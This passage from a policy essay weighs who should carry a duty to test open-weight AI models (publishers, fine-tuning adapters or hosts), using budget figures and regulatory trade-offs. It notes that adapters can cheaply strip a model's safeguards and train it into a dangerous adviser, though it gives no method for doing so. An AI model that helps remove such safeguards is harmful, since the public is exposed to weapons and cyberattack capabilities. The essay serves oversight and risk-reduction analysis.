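The publisher can do the most with the least effort. Adapters can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, so before deciding whether to publish, a publisher could give a team $3 million, C's whole budget, to remove the safeguards and train the model in a dangerous skill, then measure the result. The test would cost D 0.015% of a year's revenue. Arcee, which spent $20 million on Trinity Large, would find it much harder to afford, and a levy could cover part of the cost. If a thousand adapters each had to spend $100,000 on tests instead, the total would be $100 million.

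Publishers can reply that they can't foresee everything adapters might do, and that such tests would discourage companies from publishing weights at all. Fixing the test's budget in advance would address the first objection, because the publisher would be responsible only for what an adapter could do with that much money. The second is harder to answer. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change. A publisher that finds its model can be turned into a weapons adviser for $3 million should probably not publish it, however much openness is lost.

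American law also has little power over the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models. C could start from one of these models even if no American had tested it.

The adapter knows what it trained the model to do, and the original publisher doesn't. A duty could therefore require anyone who trains a model on material about pathogens or cyberattacks to get an outside test before publishing the result. Most adapters would be exempt. The duty would also avoid the European rule's leniency towards teams that adapt strong models, because it would depend on the kind of training rather than on how much compute the training used relative to the original. A $100,000 test would cost about 3% of C's budget. But the regulator would learn about C only if C came forward, and the threat of a fine would do little to encourage that.

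Hosts are much easier to find than the people who adapt models, and the large ones have staff to run checks. A cloud company that runs a model for its customers can record how they use it and cut off those who misuse it. A site that distributes weights can't follow a model after the download, but it could ask each uploader which model they started from and what they trained it to do. If a foreign publisher had not tested the original model, the first large host to offer it in the country could take on the duty to test it, much as an importer answers for foreign goods.

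A fair objection is that this would make hosts censors of thousands of uploads, most of them harmless. Limiting the checks to adaptations of very capable models, or to work that uploaders say is on dangerous subjects, would reduce the load, though uploaders could still lie or use another site. Any check has to happen before an upload becomes public, because a host that finds a dangerous model later can remove the page but not the copies people have already downloaded.
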